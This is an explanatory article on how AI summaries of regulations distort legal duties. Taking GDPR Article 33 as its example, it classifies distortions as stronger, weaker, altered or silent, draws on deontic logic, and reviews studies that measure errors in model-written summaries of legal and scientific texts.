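# Faithfulness of AI summaries of regulations and the measurement of subtle distortion

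## What a regulation says and what a summary of it must keep

Compliance staff, lawyers and officials use summaries written by language models to find out what a regulation requires without reading all of it. If the model invents an article, anyone who looks it up will see that it does not exist. Errors are harder to find when the summary reads well and cites the right article but gets a word or clause of the duty wrong. Researchers have tried to measure how often this happens and to build automatic tests for it.

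Article 33 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main data protection law, makes a good test case, since it is short and mixes several kinds of legal content. The GDPR's formal title is *Regulation (EU) 2016/679 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2016). A one-sentence summary of the article's first paragraph might run:

> Under Article 33 of the GDPR, organisations must report every data breach to the regulator within 72 hours.

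The sentence gives the right article number and figure, but it is still wrong. A company that follows it will report breaches that the law does not require it to report. It may also wait until the third day to report a serious breach, when the law requires it to report sooner.

### Article 33 taken apart

| Part of the rule | Wording in Article 33(1) | What it settles |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Addressee | "the controller" | Who has the duty |
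| Modality | "shall" | That this is a duty and not advice |
| Act | "notify the personal data breach to the supervisory authority" | What to do, and whom to tell |
| Trigger | "after having become aware of it" | When the clock starts |
| First limit | "without undue delay" | How fast to act |
| Second limit | "where feasible, not later than 72 hours" | The outer limit, and how firm it is |
| Exception | "unless the personal data breach is unlikely to result in a risk" | When the duty falls away |
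| Further duty | "accompanied by reasons for the delay" | What a late controller owes |

The summary kept the act and the number but replaced "the controller" with "organisations", which changes the rule's scope, meaning the persons, things, places and times it covers. Article 4 defines a controller as whoever "determines the purposes and means of the processing". A processor, such as a payroll bureau or a cloud host, handles the data on the controller's behalf. Article 33(2) requires a processor to tell the controller of a breach without undue delay. It sets no 72-hour limit, makes no exception for low risk and does not require the processor to contact the authority. A payroll bureau that relied on the one-sentence summary would notify the authority instead of the controller.

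The main standard for timing is "without undue delay", and 72 hours is the outer limit, so a controller that could have reported on the first afternoon may break the rule by reporting on the third day. "Where feasible" loosens the 72-hour limit. Both phrases are qualifiers, words that limit a rule. A controller that misses the 72 hours must still notify and explain why it is late.

The summary also leaves out when the 72 hours start, which is when the controller becomes aware of the breach. In its *Guidelines 9/2022* (2022), the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the national data protection authorities, treats a controller as aware once it is reasonably certain that a security incident has compromised personal data. If the breach happened at a processor, the Board in principle counts from when the processor told the controller. The two paragraphs therefore interact,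 because a processor that is slow to report the breach delays the start of the controller's 72 hours.

The exception is the part most open to a careless paraphrase. Article 33(1) uses a double negative, requiring a controller to notify *unless* a risk is *unlikely*. Shortening this to "notify if the breach is likely to cause a risk" changes the threshold. A controller that cannot yet tell how much harm a breach may do must notify under the original wording, but not under the paraphrase.

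Paragraph 3 of the article lists the minimum contents of the notification: the nature of the breach, a contact point, the likely consequences, and the measures the controller has taken or proposes. Paragraph 4 lets the controller send this information in phases if it cannot supply everything at once. Paragraph 5 requires it to document "any personal data breaches", including those that fall under the exception, so a controller that rightly decides not to notify must still record the breach in enough detail for the authority to check that decision later.

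### How a text signals its force

A provision's deontic modality is whether it obliges, forbids, permits or recommends, and English-language law marks it mostly with modal verbs. "Shall" and "must" impose duties. EU drafters use "shall", while British drafters have largely moved to "must". "May" gives a permission or a power, as in Article 33(4), and "may not" usually forbids. "Should" normally recommends.

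The verbs alone don't reliably show what a provision does, though. The closing formula of *Regulation (EU) 2016/679* states that it "shall be binding in its entirety", which orders nobody to do anything. Article 6 sets a condition when it provides that processing "shall be lawful only if" one of six grounds applies. A program that counted every "shall" as an obligation would misclassify both.

The legal force of a sentence also depends on where it appears in the document. An EU regulation opens with recitals, numbered paragraphs that explain why the legislator acted, and the articles follow. The Court of Justice of the EU held in *Nilsson* (1998) that a recital has no binding force of its own and cannot justify a departure from the articles, though courts do use recitals to interpret them. By convention, recitals avoid mandatory language. Recital 85 of the GDPR describes the same breach notification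 as Article 33, with the same 72 hours, but says the controller "should" make it. A model that took its wording from the recital would present an obligation as a recommendation, even though the wording came from the regulation.

Some regulators label the legal force of each provision. The Handbook of the UK Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) does this with a letter after the provision. R marks a rule, which binds the firms it addresses, and a breach can lead to enforcement. G marks guidance, which is not binding. E marks an evidential provision, which is tied to a rule that it names. Breaking an evidential provision carries no penalty in itself. Depending on the provision, either breaking it tends to show that the firm has broken the named rule, or following it tends to show that the firm has complied with that rule. The R in PRIN 2.1.1R, the provision that contains the FCA's Principles for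 Businesses, therefore shows that the Principles are binding. A summary that merges several provisions into one paragraph usually drops these letters, so its reader can no longer tell which provisions are binding.

### Definitions, cross-references and exceptions

A provision rarely contains everything needed to apply it. Article 33 uses the term "personal data breach", which Article 4 defines to include accidental loss and destruction as well as hacks and leaks. A firm that accidentally wipes its only copy of a customer file has therefore had a breach, even if no outsider saw the file. Article 33 also refers to the "supervisory authority competent in accordance with Article 55", so the reader needs Article 55 to find out which country's authority to tell. Other limits appear elsewhere in the regulation without a cross-reference. Article 2 excludes purely personal or household activity from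 the whole regulation, so a private person who loses a phone full of friends' numbers does not have to notify the authority, but Article 33 does not mention this exclusion.

*GraphCompliance* (Chung, Ko and colleagues, 2025) describes a system for checking facts against regulations. It gives an invented example of what goes wrong when software retrieves only the passage that looks most relevant. A rule requires firms to delete controlled records within 24 hours, and a firm deletes an audit record after 36 hours. Under that rule alone, the firm is in violation. But a second provision exempts "Class R" records from the rule, and a third defines Class R as records kept for regulatory audits, so the 24-hour rule does not apply. A summary can mislead in the same way, even if each sentence is accurate, when the model was given only the first provision.

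In another of the paper's examples, two regulations contain an identical sentence forbidding an operator to interrupt its service. The regulation for critical infrastructure counts an outage of more than five minutes as an interruption, while the one for ordinary digital services sets the threshold at 15 minutes. A 12-minute outage breaks only the first rule, but a summary that quoted the shared sentence word for word would not show the difference.

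Legal rules are also defeasible, which means that a later clause can cancel what an earlier one seemed to settle. Article 9 of the GDPR shows this in three steps:

- Paragraph 1 prohibits the processing of sensitive data, such as data about health, religion or sexual orientation.
- Paragraph 2(a) lifts the ban where the person has given explicit consent.
- The same point then restores the ban where EU or national law provides that the person may not lift it.

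If a clinic has a patient's signed consent but is in a country with such a law, a summary that stops at the first step gives the answer no, which happens to be right, and one that stops at the second gives the wrong answer, yes. In a country without such a law, the first summary is the wrong one. Readers need the whole source to know which of its sentences still apply.

### Faithfulness and truth

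Faithfulness is agreement between a summary and its source text, which is separate from truth about the world. Article 33 illustrates the difference because the EU is in the process of changing it. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to EU digital law. It would extend the deadline to 96 hours and focus on higher-risk incidents, according to the European Parliament's summary of the proposal. A draft from the Council of the EU (2026), where the member states' governments negotiate, appears to return the deadline to 72 hours but would require notification only where a breach is likely to result in a *high* risk. This would reverse the present default, under which the controller must notify unless it can rule out a likely risk.

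None of this is law yet. The Council of the EU announced its agreed position on 21 October 2026 in *Digital rulebook* (2026). White reported the next day, in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*, that talks between the institutions cannot begin until the Parliament settles its own position.

A summary of the Commission's proposal that gives "96 hours" is faithful to its source but wrong about the law in force. If the amendment passes, even a perfect summary of the 2016 text will be out of date. "Article 33 GDPR" can also now mean two texts, because Britain kept its own copy of the regulation after leaving the EU and amends it separately. Comparing a summary with its source cannot detect these problems, so someone has to confirm separately that the source is the right version.

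A summary can be unfaithful by adding or altering something (a commission error), such as "every data breach", or by leaving out something in the source (an omission), such as the reasons for delay. The common term "hallucination" means content that the source, or the law that the model cites, does not support. The term covers commission errors but not omissions, so a summary without hallucinations can still mislead its reader.

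### When an omission matters

Every summary leaves something out. Article 33 has about 270 words. DATUREX's *Art. 33 GDPR*, a web page from a Dresden firm that supplies data protection officers to other companies, prints the article under a summary of about 60 words that is labelled as AI-generated. This summary is much better than the sentence at the start of this section because it names controllers, keeps "without undue delay" and "where feasible", counts the deadline from when the controller becomes aware of the breach, and includes the exception and the processor's duty.

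Whether a summary's omissions do harm depends on who is reading. A workable test is whether a reader with a stated purpose would act differently after reading only the summary than after reading the full text. A distortion is material if it changes what that reader must, may or need not do. International accounting standards use "material" in much the same way, for information whose omission or misstatement could reasonably be expected to influence the decisions of people who rely on the accounts.

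An incident manager can safely use the DATUREX summary to decide whether to notify and how soon. However, the summary omits the requirement to give reasons for a late notification, which a manager on day four would need to know. It also omits paragraph 5, so a manager who concludes that risk is unlikely may close the file without keeping a record, which would breach the article. A subtler problem is that its last sentence puts the processor's duty to tell the controller next to the required contents of "the notification". A processor's employee could easily think the list of contents applies to the processor's own message, but Article 33(3) applies it to the controller's notification to the authority.

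Other omissions matter less. The summary drops the approximate number of people and records affected, which matters to someone filling in the form but not to someone deciding whether to notify. Two careful checkers could therefore disagree about the omission and each be right for the reader they had in mind, unless someone specifies the summary's purpose beforehand. Even then, the summary may be used for another purpose, since a note written for a board meeting can end up in a procedures manual.

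Overstating a requirement can also be a material distortion. Summarizing Article 33 as "report every breach" is one example, because it makes optional reports mandatory. Some firms may still sensibly adopt that rule as house policy because they would rather report too much than too little.

### Who relies on these summaries

Figures on the use of AI to summarise regulations are patchy. The most specific come from *The State of AI in EHS and Sustainability* (2026), a survey published in April by NAEM, an American association for environment, health and safety managers. *Why AI Summaries Are Not Enough for EPA and OSHA Regulatory Compliance* (Tucker, 2026) reports that 81% of the survey's respondents use AI to summarise regulations, guidance documents and reports. Tucker works for Dakota Software, which sells compliance software, and 3E, another vendor, gives the same percentage. The survey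 also found that 94% use AI at all, but Tucker describes these respondents as professionals and 3E describes them as departments. Cority, a sponsor of the research, says in *The State of AI In EHS & Sustainability* (2026) that the responses came from 109 companies, in which case 81% would be about 88 of them. This small sample is enough to show that the practice is common in one profession, but not to estimate how common it is in banks, law firms or ministries.

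The survey covered difficulties but did not test whether the summaries were right. According to Tucker, 48% of respondents named inconsistent outputs and data quality, and 49% named a lack of in-house expertise. One respondent wrote that inaccuracies were "abundant and not always caught" in reviews of large documents, and that checking the results often used up the time saved.

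## The kinds of distortion and how each changes a rule

Some mistakes in a summary lead a firm to do more than the law requires, and others lead it to do less or to do the wrong thing. Logic gives a way to sort them. One text entails another if the second must be true whenever the first is. "The controller must notify the authority and keep a record" entails "the controller must keep a record", but the reverse does not hold. When a summary and its source differ on a single point, such as who has the duty or when the clock starts, there are four possibilities:

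- The summary is stronger if it entails the source but the source does not entail it.
- It is weaker if the source entails it but it does not entail the source.
- It is altered if neither entails the other.
- It is silent if it contains nothing on that point.

Silence, where the summary omits a duty, is strictly the extreme case of weakness. It deserves its own class because an omitted duty, unlike a weakened one, leaves no sentence for a checker to question.

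A summary must be compared with the regulation point by point, because one sentence can be too strong on some points and too weak on others. "Organisations must report every data breach within 72 hours" is too strong about who must report and which breaches they must report, but too weak about speed, because it omits "without undue delay". The classes of distortion also don't match the division between errors of commission and omission, since omitting a limit makes a rule stronger, while omitting a duty leaves it unstated.

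Many automatic checkers test only whether the source entails each sentence of the summary. A perfect version of this one-way test would reject statements that strengthen or alter a rule, but it would pass statements that weaken one, because the source entails them. It would also miss omitted duties, because there would be no sentence to test.

### Stronger and altered versions

Suppose a summary of Article 33 drops the exception and reads: "Controllers must notify the supervisory authority of every personal data breach." A firm that relies on this sentence will report even the loss of a securely encrypted laptop whose contents it has backed up.

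If a summary drops "where feasible", the rule becomes "Controllers must notify within 72 hours". A company whose systems were down for four days may believe it broke the law before it could file. It might call its lawyers first, which would delay the notice further.

Replacing "controllers" with "organisations" can do more harm, because a processor may then notify the authority but not the controller. A statement can therefore be logically too strong and still lead someone to neglect a real duty.

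In *Stop Trusting "AI Summaries." They Are Rewriting Your Care Rules*, the linguist Agustin Startari imagines a health care rule under which a provider must schedule a follow-up within 48 hours for high-risk patients, as defined in an annex, and should do so for other patients. His imagined AI summary requires the follow-up "for all patients". This changes "should" to "must" for the other patients and drops the definition that separated the two groups. Startari calls such changes common but gives no counts.

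An altered version of Article 33 might read, "The controller must notify the authority within 72 hours of the breach." In the article, the 72 hours start when the controller becomes aware of the breach. The two starting points are incompatible, so neither rule about when the period starts follows from the other. But a controller cannot become aware of a breach before it happens, so the false deadline is never later than the true one, and a controller that meets it also meets the article's 72-hour limit.

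The harm comes when the firm discovers the breach late. If an intruder copies a customer file on 1 March and the controller finds out on 22 March, the outer limit under the article is 25 March, but the deadline under the summary was 4 March. A manager who believes the summary may see no further reason to hurry, or may apologise to the authority for being late when the firm is still on time.

Some alterations do not err on the side of caution. "Controllers must notify the people affected within 72 hours" names the wrong recipient. A firm that follows it will notify its customers but not the regulator. Article 34 does require notice to the people affected, but only for high-risk breaches, and it sets no 72-hour limit.

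### Why a weaker version misleads

Now change "must" to "may": "Where a breach is likely to result in a risk, the controller may notify the supervisory authority." Nothing in this sentence is false. Deontic logic, the logic of obligation and permission, shows why. In its standard system, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Deontic Logic* (2006) sets out, OB p means that p is obligatory, and the other statuses follow by definition:

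- p is permissible (PE p) if its opposite is not obligatory: ¬OB¬p.
- p is omissible (OM p) if p itself is not obligatory: ¬OB p.
- p is optional (OP p) if it is both permissible and omissible.

The axiom OB p → ¬OB¬p rules out conflicting duties. Its right-hand side is the definition of PE p, so whatever is obligatory is also permissible. The same result follows from considering all possible situations in which everyone meets every obligation. An act is obligatory if it happens in all of them and permissible if it happens in at least one, and the system assumes that at least one such situation exists.

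Article 33 therefore entails that the controller may notify, but an incident manager who reads "may notify" will normally conclude that notification is optional. The word "may" obscures the fact that the article requires notification where a risk is likely and makes it optional only where a risk is unlikely.

The extra conclusion comes from what the philosopher H. P. Grice called implicature, where someone conveys more than the words strictly mean. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Implicature*, someone who says "Some athletes smoke" usually conveys that not all of them do. In a scalar implicature like this one, the speaker chooses the weaker of two available statements and so suggests that the stronger one is untrue. Laurence Horn's *Some reflections on scalar strength* (2021) lists several scales that run from weaker to stronger words, including "might, should, must"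 and "or, and". "May", when it grants permission, is likewise weaker than "must".

A speaker can cancel an implicature but not an entailment. For example, adding "indeed, all do" to the remark about athletes does not contradict it. "Controllers may notify the authority, and indeed they must" is also consistent, though odd, but a summary rarely includes the second half.

A sentence can have an implicature even if the language model that wrote it doesn't mean anything. Grice defined implicature as something a speaker means, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also applies the term to sentences, where people customarily use a form of words to convey the extra message. Readers of "may notify" draw the usual conclusion whether a person or a model wrote it.

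This exposes a gap in the one-way test. The test rejects "the controller need not notify", because Article 33 contradicts it where a risk is likely, but accepts "the controller may notify", even though both will often lead a reader to do nothing.

"Should", like "ought", leaves room for not doing the thing, while "must" does not. A person can sensibly tell a colleague that she can skip a meeting but ought to attend. A newer revision of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Deontic Logic* points out that logicians routinely read OB as "ought" but define permission in a way that fits "must". A checker that translated both "must notify" and "should notify" as OB would treat a legal duty and a recommendation as equivalent.

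Narrowing the duty-holder also produces a true sentence that misleads. "Hospitals must notify the authority of a breach unless it is unlikely to result in a risk" follows from Article 33, because hospitals are controllers of their patients' data. But a retailer that reads this in a general guide to the GDPR may conclude that only hospitals have this duty and fail to report its own breach. The same sentence would not mislead readers of a handbook for hospital staff, who would expect it to mention only hospitals.

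### "And", "or" and Ross's paradox

Article 33 requires a controller to notify the authority of a risky breach and to document it. A summary that replaces "and" with "or" would read "The controller must notify the authority or document the breach." A controller that only documents the breach would comply with the summary but break the law. The same swap can make the outer time limit optional, as in "without undue delay or within 72 hours."

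Standard deontic logic nevertheless derives both "or" sentences from the source. The Danish philosopher Alf Ross described the problem in 1941. In the standard system, if it is obligatory to mail a letter, then it is also obligatory to mail the letter or burn it. This follows from a rule called inheritance, under which OB p implies OB q whenever p logically implies q. Here, mailing the letter logically implies mailing it or burning it. Someone who burns the letter can then claim to have met the second obligation.

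According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, philosophers have answered Ross in two main ways. Some keep inheritance and accept that the derived sentence is true. They say it sounds wrong because nobody who knew that John ought to mail the letter would say only that he ought to mail it or burn it. On this view, "notify or document" is misleading in the same way as "may notify". Others, including Frank Jackson and Lou Goble, reject inheritance, and a checker built on their kind of logic could reject the "or" sentence.

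Rejecting the rule complicates the checking of summaries. A short summary often depends on the inference from "must do A and B" to "must do A". If logically equivalent statements are interchangeable, that inference leads back to Ross's conclusion. "Mail the letter" is equivalent to "mail the letter, and mail it or burn it", so if a duty to do two things always implies a duty to do each, the duty to mail the letter implies a duty to mail it or burn it. A logic that blocks Ross's conclusion must therefore also restrict the inference that lets a summary state only one of two duties.

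A visitor who is told "You may sleep on the sofa-bed or in the guest room" normally understands that either is fine. That conclusion does not follow in standard deontic logic, but "you may do A or B" does follow from "you may do A". In that logic, Article 33 therefore entails "the controller may notify the authority or stay silent", which a reader would take as permission to stay silent.

An older version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Deontic Logic* shows that repairing the checker by adding the reader's inference as a rule would make everything permitted if anything is. The system already derives permission to do A or B from permission to do A, for any B, and the new rule would then yield permission to do B.

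The opposite swap, from "or" to "and", usually makes a duty stronger. Article 33(3) requires the notification to describe the measures "taken or proposed to be taken". If this becomes "taken and proposed" in a summary, a controller that has only planned measures may delay its notification until it has carried some out.

The effect reverses when the conjunction is in a condition. Article 4 defines a breach partly by "accidental or unlawful" destruction or loss of data. A summary that says "accidental and unlawful" would exclude destruction by a deliberate attacker because it isn't accidental, which would weaken the duty to notify. A checker therefore has to identify where a conjunction appears in a rule before it can tell whether changing it strengthens or weakens the rule.

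### Missing duty-holders and definitions

A passive sentence can omit who has to act. ISW Legal's web page on Article 33 includes the line "All breaches must be documented internally", but Article 33(5) places that duty on the controller. This omission will probably do little harm beyond leading a processor to keep a log that the paragraph doesn't require of it. "The authority must be notified" is riskier, because a retailer and its cloud host could both read it and each leave the job to the other.

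Deontic logicians distinguish what ought to be the case from what a particular person ought to do. If OB means "it is obligatory that" and BA p means that a given person brings p about, then OB BA p gives that person a duty, while OB p requires only that p happen. Bringing p about implies that p happens, so in the standard system OB BA p implies OB p. A passive sentence that omits the person therefore follows from the active one, and it passes the one-way test even though it is weaker.

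Nouns, like verbs, can leave out who is involved. ISW Legal also lists "72-hour clock runs from awareness" as a key point, which is correct but omits whose awareness counts. If a processor finds a breach on Monday and tells the controller on Wednesday, a reader could easily start the clock on Monday instead of Wednesday.

When a summary omits a definition, readers fall back on the term's ordinary meaning, which may make the rule broader or narrower. "Data leak" is narrower than "personal data breach". Legiscope, a compliance vendor, gives the example of ransomware that makes data inaccessible without copying it, which counts as a breach. A firm whose summary mentioned only leaks might restore its systems without notifying anyone. "Security incident" is too broad, because it would also cover the theft of engineering drawings that contain no personal data.

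### Changed thresholds and superseded text

The paraphrase "notify if a risk is likely" is weaker than Article 33. The article entails it, because a likely risk is not an unlikely one, but readers tend to take "if" to mean "only if". If the summary includes the word "only", the article no longer entails it and the one-way test can reject it. Human writers make this mistake too. Legiscope describes a misdirected email containing one person's health data as notifiable "if it results in a risk to that individual", which suggests that a controller should wait until it has established the risk.

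The pending reform of the GDPR could lead to a larger change of threshold in summaries. The Commission's proposal would require a controller to notify only a breach "likely to result in a high risk", according to a comparison with the present wording by LexBlog (2025), a publisher of legal blogs.

A model might present the proposal, with its 96-hour deadline, as current law: "Where a breach is likely to result in a high risk, the controller must notify the authority within 96 hours." The law in force entails this sentence for any controller able to report within 72 hours, because the existing duty already applies at a lower level of risk and a notification sent within 72 hours also meets a 96-hour deadline. So the test could pass a summary whose readers would report some breaches a day late and others not at all. A perfect test would catch the sentence "the deadline is 96 hours", because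 the deadline is 72.

A summary written before an amendment can misstate the rule once the amendment becomes law. In *RegTrack*, Yu, Li and Ostarek (2026) compared successive versions of six EU laws on the environment, transport and emissions, provision by provision. They found 347 cases in which a provision kept its place but its wording changed, and in 266 of these the legal meaning changed too.

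One example comes from the EU's emissions trading directive. Until 2023, one of its paragraphs let aircraft operators and other operators use allowances from other member states to meet their obligations. An amendment that year added shipping companies. The two versions are worded similarly, but a shipping company that relied on a summary of the earlier one would not learn that the rule now applies to it.

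The same data show that a rule's requirements can depend partly on a cross-reference. A provision on scrapped vehicles used to require storage and treatment in line with Article 4 of a 1975 directive. By July 2018 it referred to Article 4 of a 2008 directive instead and also required compliance with the "waste hierarchy", a ranking that puts preventing and reusing waste ahead of disposal. A summary that mentioned only "EU waste rules" would fit both versions, so readers couldn't tell from it that the requirements had changed.

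A summary should therefore state a date and a jurisdiction. A good model is the British government's legislation website, where the page for Article 33 of *Regulation (EU) 2016/679 of the European Parliament and of the Council* covers the UK version and has a notice that the text includes all changes known to be in force by 6 August 2026 and that more may follow.

### A duty that disappears

If a summary omits the duty to give reasons for a late notification, a controller that relies on it and notifies on the fifth day will send an incomplete notification. A reviewer who checks the summary by imagining a firm that does everything on time will miss the omission, because the duty applies only when a notification is late. Deontic logicians call a duty that arises when someone has violated another duty a contrary-to-duty obligation. The duty to give reasons is one whenever the controller could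 have met the 72-hour limit.

These duties also make it hard to translate a regulation into standard deontic logic. The philosopher Roderick Chisholm showed in 1963 that the system cannot represent them faithfully. In his example, Jones ought to go and help his neighbours, and if he goes, he ought to tell them he is coming. If he does not go, he ought not to tell them, and in fact he does not go. These four statements are compatible, but the most natural translation yields both a duty to tell and a duty not to tell. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy shows that the obvious alternatives fail too. A formal comparison of Article 33 with its summary would therefore need a richer logic to represent the late-notification rule properly.

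Omitting a cross-reference is a less dramatic distortion, but without the reference to Article 55, a company with offices in several countries may write to the wrong authority.

### A qualifier the audience does not need

Sometimes the reader doesn't need the reference to Article 55. A guide headed "For dental practices that operate only in Ireland" could drop it and name the Irish authority instead: "The practice must notify the Data Protection Commission of a personal data breach without ..."

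On a strict comparison, the guide's instruction to notify the Irish Commission is a distortion, and the one-way test would flag it. Article 33 does not mention the Irish Commission, so it does not entail a duty to notify it, and a Spanish firm that followed the guide would notify the wrong country's regulator. The instruction would not lead any Irish dentist to do anything wrong, though.

The British version of Article 33 made a similar cut. It has "the Commissioner" where the EU text has the authority competent under Article 55, as reproduced on the law firm Mishcon de Reya's page *Art. 33 GDPR Notification of a personal data breach to the Commissioner*. Although this was a change in the law and not a summary, it shows that the longer phrase is unnecessary where there is only one authority to notify.

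The four classes can handle the Irish guide if the comparison includes its heading, which identifies the audience. Articles 33 and 55 entail the guide's sentence, given that the reader is a dental practice operating only in Ireland and that the Commission is the Irish authority. For this reader, the guide and the regulation require the same notification, so the sentence does not distort the rule.

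Yu and colleagues used a similar test to decide whether an amendment had changed a provision's meaning. Under their "Compliance Impact Rule", an amendment changes the meaning if it requires a manufacturer to alter its behaviour or reporting, and otherwise it is a rewording. Their annotators agreed closely, with a Cohen's kappa (a measure of agreement beyond chance) of 0.93. But the annotators had all seen the same automatic suggestions first, and they were comparing one legal text with another. Comparing a law with a plain-language guide is probably harder, because the guide changes nearly every word.

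A qualifier is irrelevant under this test only if it cannot change the answer in any case the audience could face. A summary for a bank should keep "where feasible" even if the bank has a response team on duty day and night, because an attack could take down its email and records for a week. The facts about the audience can also change. If the Irish practice opens a branch in Belfast, that branch falls under UK law and a different regulator, so the guide is wrong for it.

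### The distortions side by side

The last column assumes a perfect checker that has the right version of Article 33 and tests only whether the article entails each sentence of the summary.

| Distortion | Logical class | Likely compliance error | Caught by a one-way test? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Exception dropped ("every breach") | Stronger | Reports breaches that need no report | Yes |
| "Where feasible" dropped | Stronger | Treats an unavoidable delay as a violation and hesitates to file | Yes |
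| "Controllers" becomes "organisations" | Stronger | A processor notifies the authority and not the controller | Yes |
| Measures "taken or proposed" becomes "taken and proposed" | Stronger | Holds back the notification until it has taken some measures | Yes |
| "Must" becomes "may" | Weaker | Treats a required notification as optional | No |
| Duty narrowed to hospitals | Weaker | Other controllers do not notify | No |
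| "Notify and document" becomes "notify or document" | Weaker | Writes up the breach and tells nobody | No, unless the logic rejects inheritance |
| Passive without a duty-holder | Weaker | Controller and processor each leave the job to the other | No |
| "Personal data breach" becomes "data leak" | Weaker | Ignores lost or locked data | No |
| "Unless unlikely" becomes "if likely" | Weaker | Waits while the risk is unclear | Only if the summary has "only if" |
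| Clock starts at the breach | Altered, with a stricter deadline | Thinks a breach discovered late is already out of time | Yes |
| People affected replace the authority | Altered | Writes to customers and not to the regulator | Yes |
| Reasons for delay left out | Silent | Sends a late notification without an explanation | No |
| Reference to Article 55 left out | Silent | Notifies the wrong country's authority | No |
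| Proposed or superseded text given as current | Depends on the change | Follows a rule that is not in force | Only where the text in force does not entail it |

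## How often AI summaries drop or change limits

Few researchers have tested AI summaries of regulations and official notices, and they have mostly scored general quality without counting dropped exceptions or weakened duties. The detailed counts of such errors come from science and medicine.

### Legal and official texts

*BOE-XSUM* (Fernández García, de la Rosa and colleagues, 2025) pairs 3,648 documents from Spain's official gazette with plain-language summaries, which the researchers edited from a journalist's social media posts. The documents range from ambassadors' appointments to royal decrees and court rulings. The summaries average 17 words, roughly one word for every 200 in the original.

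The team had language models summarise the documents and scored the results by how closely they resembled the edited summaries. A small model they had trained on the collection scored 0.416 on BERTScore, a measure of similarity in meaning. The best model without that training, DeepSeek-R1, scored 0.335. The paper's abstract reports these scores as "accuracies" of 41.6% and 33.5%, but they are not shares of correct summaries, and a summary can closely resemble the edited one and still lack a condition. The team also doubted the scores, partly because longer summaries, which may be more informative, tended to score lower.

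One example is more useful than the scores. The edited summary of a decree explains that evangelical clergy who can prove they served before 1999 will receive a retirement pension. A trained model wrote only that a royal decree amends Royal Decree 369/1999 "on terms and" before stopping. It named the right decree but left out who benefits and on what condition.

American regulators compress their documents just as heavily. Documents from the Securities and Exchange Commission and the Internal Revenue Service can be more than 200 times as long as the agencies' own abstracts. Researchers can conveniently score AI summaries against these abstracts, but if an abstract omits an exception, this method will not penalise a summary that omits it too.

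In *Modeling Motivated Reasoning in Law*, Cho, Hoyle and Hermstrüwer (2025) checked summaries for specific contents, though the summaries were of court judgments. They had two models, OpenAI's o1 and Meta's Llama 3.3 70B, each summarise 200 decisions of the Swiss Federal Supreme Court four times. Half the decisions were in criminal law and half in private law. For a criminal case, the prompts asked for a summary as a judge, a prosecutor, a defence attorney or with no role. Other models then listed the facts in each decision and checked which of those facts each of the 1,600 summaries included.

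Summaries for attorneys included fewer facts than those for judges or for no stated role, even though they were longer. In criminal cases, o1's summaries averaged 670 words for a defence attorney and 380 for a judge. Three reviewers with Swiss legal training saw the same pattern in ten cases. But the judge's prompt began by asking for the facts, while the attorney's began by asking for arguments that supported the client, so the instructions may explain some of the omissions.

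It is less clear whether the models picked facts to suit one side. The researchers subtracted the share of unfavourable facts that a summary included from the share of favourable ones. Defence summaries scored 0.012 or 0.041, depending on which model labelled the facts. Summaries written without an assigned role scored slightly higher, at 0.047 and 0.048. Human reviewers still judged all of o1's defence summaries favourable to the defence, perhaps because they responded to the argument as well as the choice of facts. A compliance team that asks for a summary of a rule "from our point of view" could get a similarly selective answer.

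The best-known comparison of AI and human summaries of official documents is now mainly of historical interest. Amazon Web Services ran it for the Australian Securities and Investments Commission (ASIC), the corporate regulator, between 15 January and 16 February 2024, according to ASIC's report as quoted by interest.co.nz. The model was Llama2-70B, which Meta released in 2023. It summarised five submissions to a parliamentary inquiry into audit and consultancy firms, focusing on mentions of ASIC, recommendations and references to more regulation, according to an account quoted in Language Log's *Australian government assessment of AI vs. human performance*.

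Riotact (2024) reported that ASIC staff did the same task as the model, with the same instructions. According to Futurism, reviewers who did not know which summaries came from the model gave the AI summaries 47% and the human ones 81%. They complained of wrong information, missing nuance and misplaced context. The percentages are scores, so they don't show how many statements were wrong. The sample was also small, at five submissions. *Humans outperform AI in Australian govt trial* (Information Age) noted at the time that ASIC expected later models to do better.

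### Broader conclusions in science summaries

In 2025, Peters and Chin-Yee, in *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, compared 4,900 summaries by ten models with the original texts. The models summarised up to 200 abstracts, half from medical journals and half from journals that cover many sciences, and some also summarised 100 full medical articles. The researchers looked for three ways in which a summary can widen a conclusion:

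- It turns a statement about a specific or counted group into a generic one about a whole category, such as "parental warmth is protective".
- It moves a result from the past tense, which describes one sample, into the present.
- It turns a description into a recommendation.

In one abstract, the diabetes drug dulaglutide, at either of two weekly doses, controlled blood sugar better than a placebo over 26 weeks in young people with type 2 diabetes. Llama 3.3 70B's summary left out the doses, the period and the comparison with a placebo, and described the drug as "an effective and safe treatment option" for such patients.

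When GPT-4 Turbo summarised the 200 abstracts with a plain prompt, it introduced generic statements in 51 cases, the present tense in 41 and recommendations in only five. Of these changes, adding a recommendation is the closest to changing the modality of a legal rule.

The table covers the 100 medical abstracts, 20 of which already had a broad conclusion. Each figure is the number of summaries with a broad conclusion, minus 20. The step-by-step prompt told the model to take a deep breath and work through the task in stages, and the accuracy prompt told it not to introduce inaccuracies.

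| Model | Plain prompt | Step-by-step prompt | Accuracy prompt |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 14 | 17 | 26 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 30 | 30 | 36 |
| Llama 2 70B | 31 | not tested | not tested |
| Claude 2 | −1 | not tested | not tested |
| ChatGPT-4o | 45 | 55 | 60 |
| ChatGPT-4.5 | 21 | not tested | not tested |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 69 | 56 | 73 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 11 | 19 | 4 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 20 | not tested | not tested |
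| DeepSeek | 26 | 48 | 67 |

The three worst models, DeepSeek, ChatGPT-4o and Llama 3.3 70B, had rates of broad conclusions ranging from 26% to 73%. Asking for accuracy usually made such conclusions more likely. It nearly doubled their odds across the models (an odds ratio of 1.90), although it helped Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

Peters and Chin-Yee also concluded that newer models tended to do worse. That was true of ChatGPT-4o and Llama 3.3, but with the plain prompt, DeepSeek and ChatGPT-4.5 did slightly better than the older GPT-4 Turbo and Llama 2.

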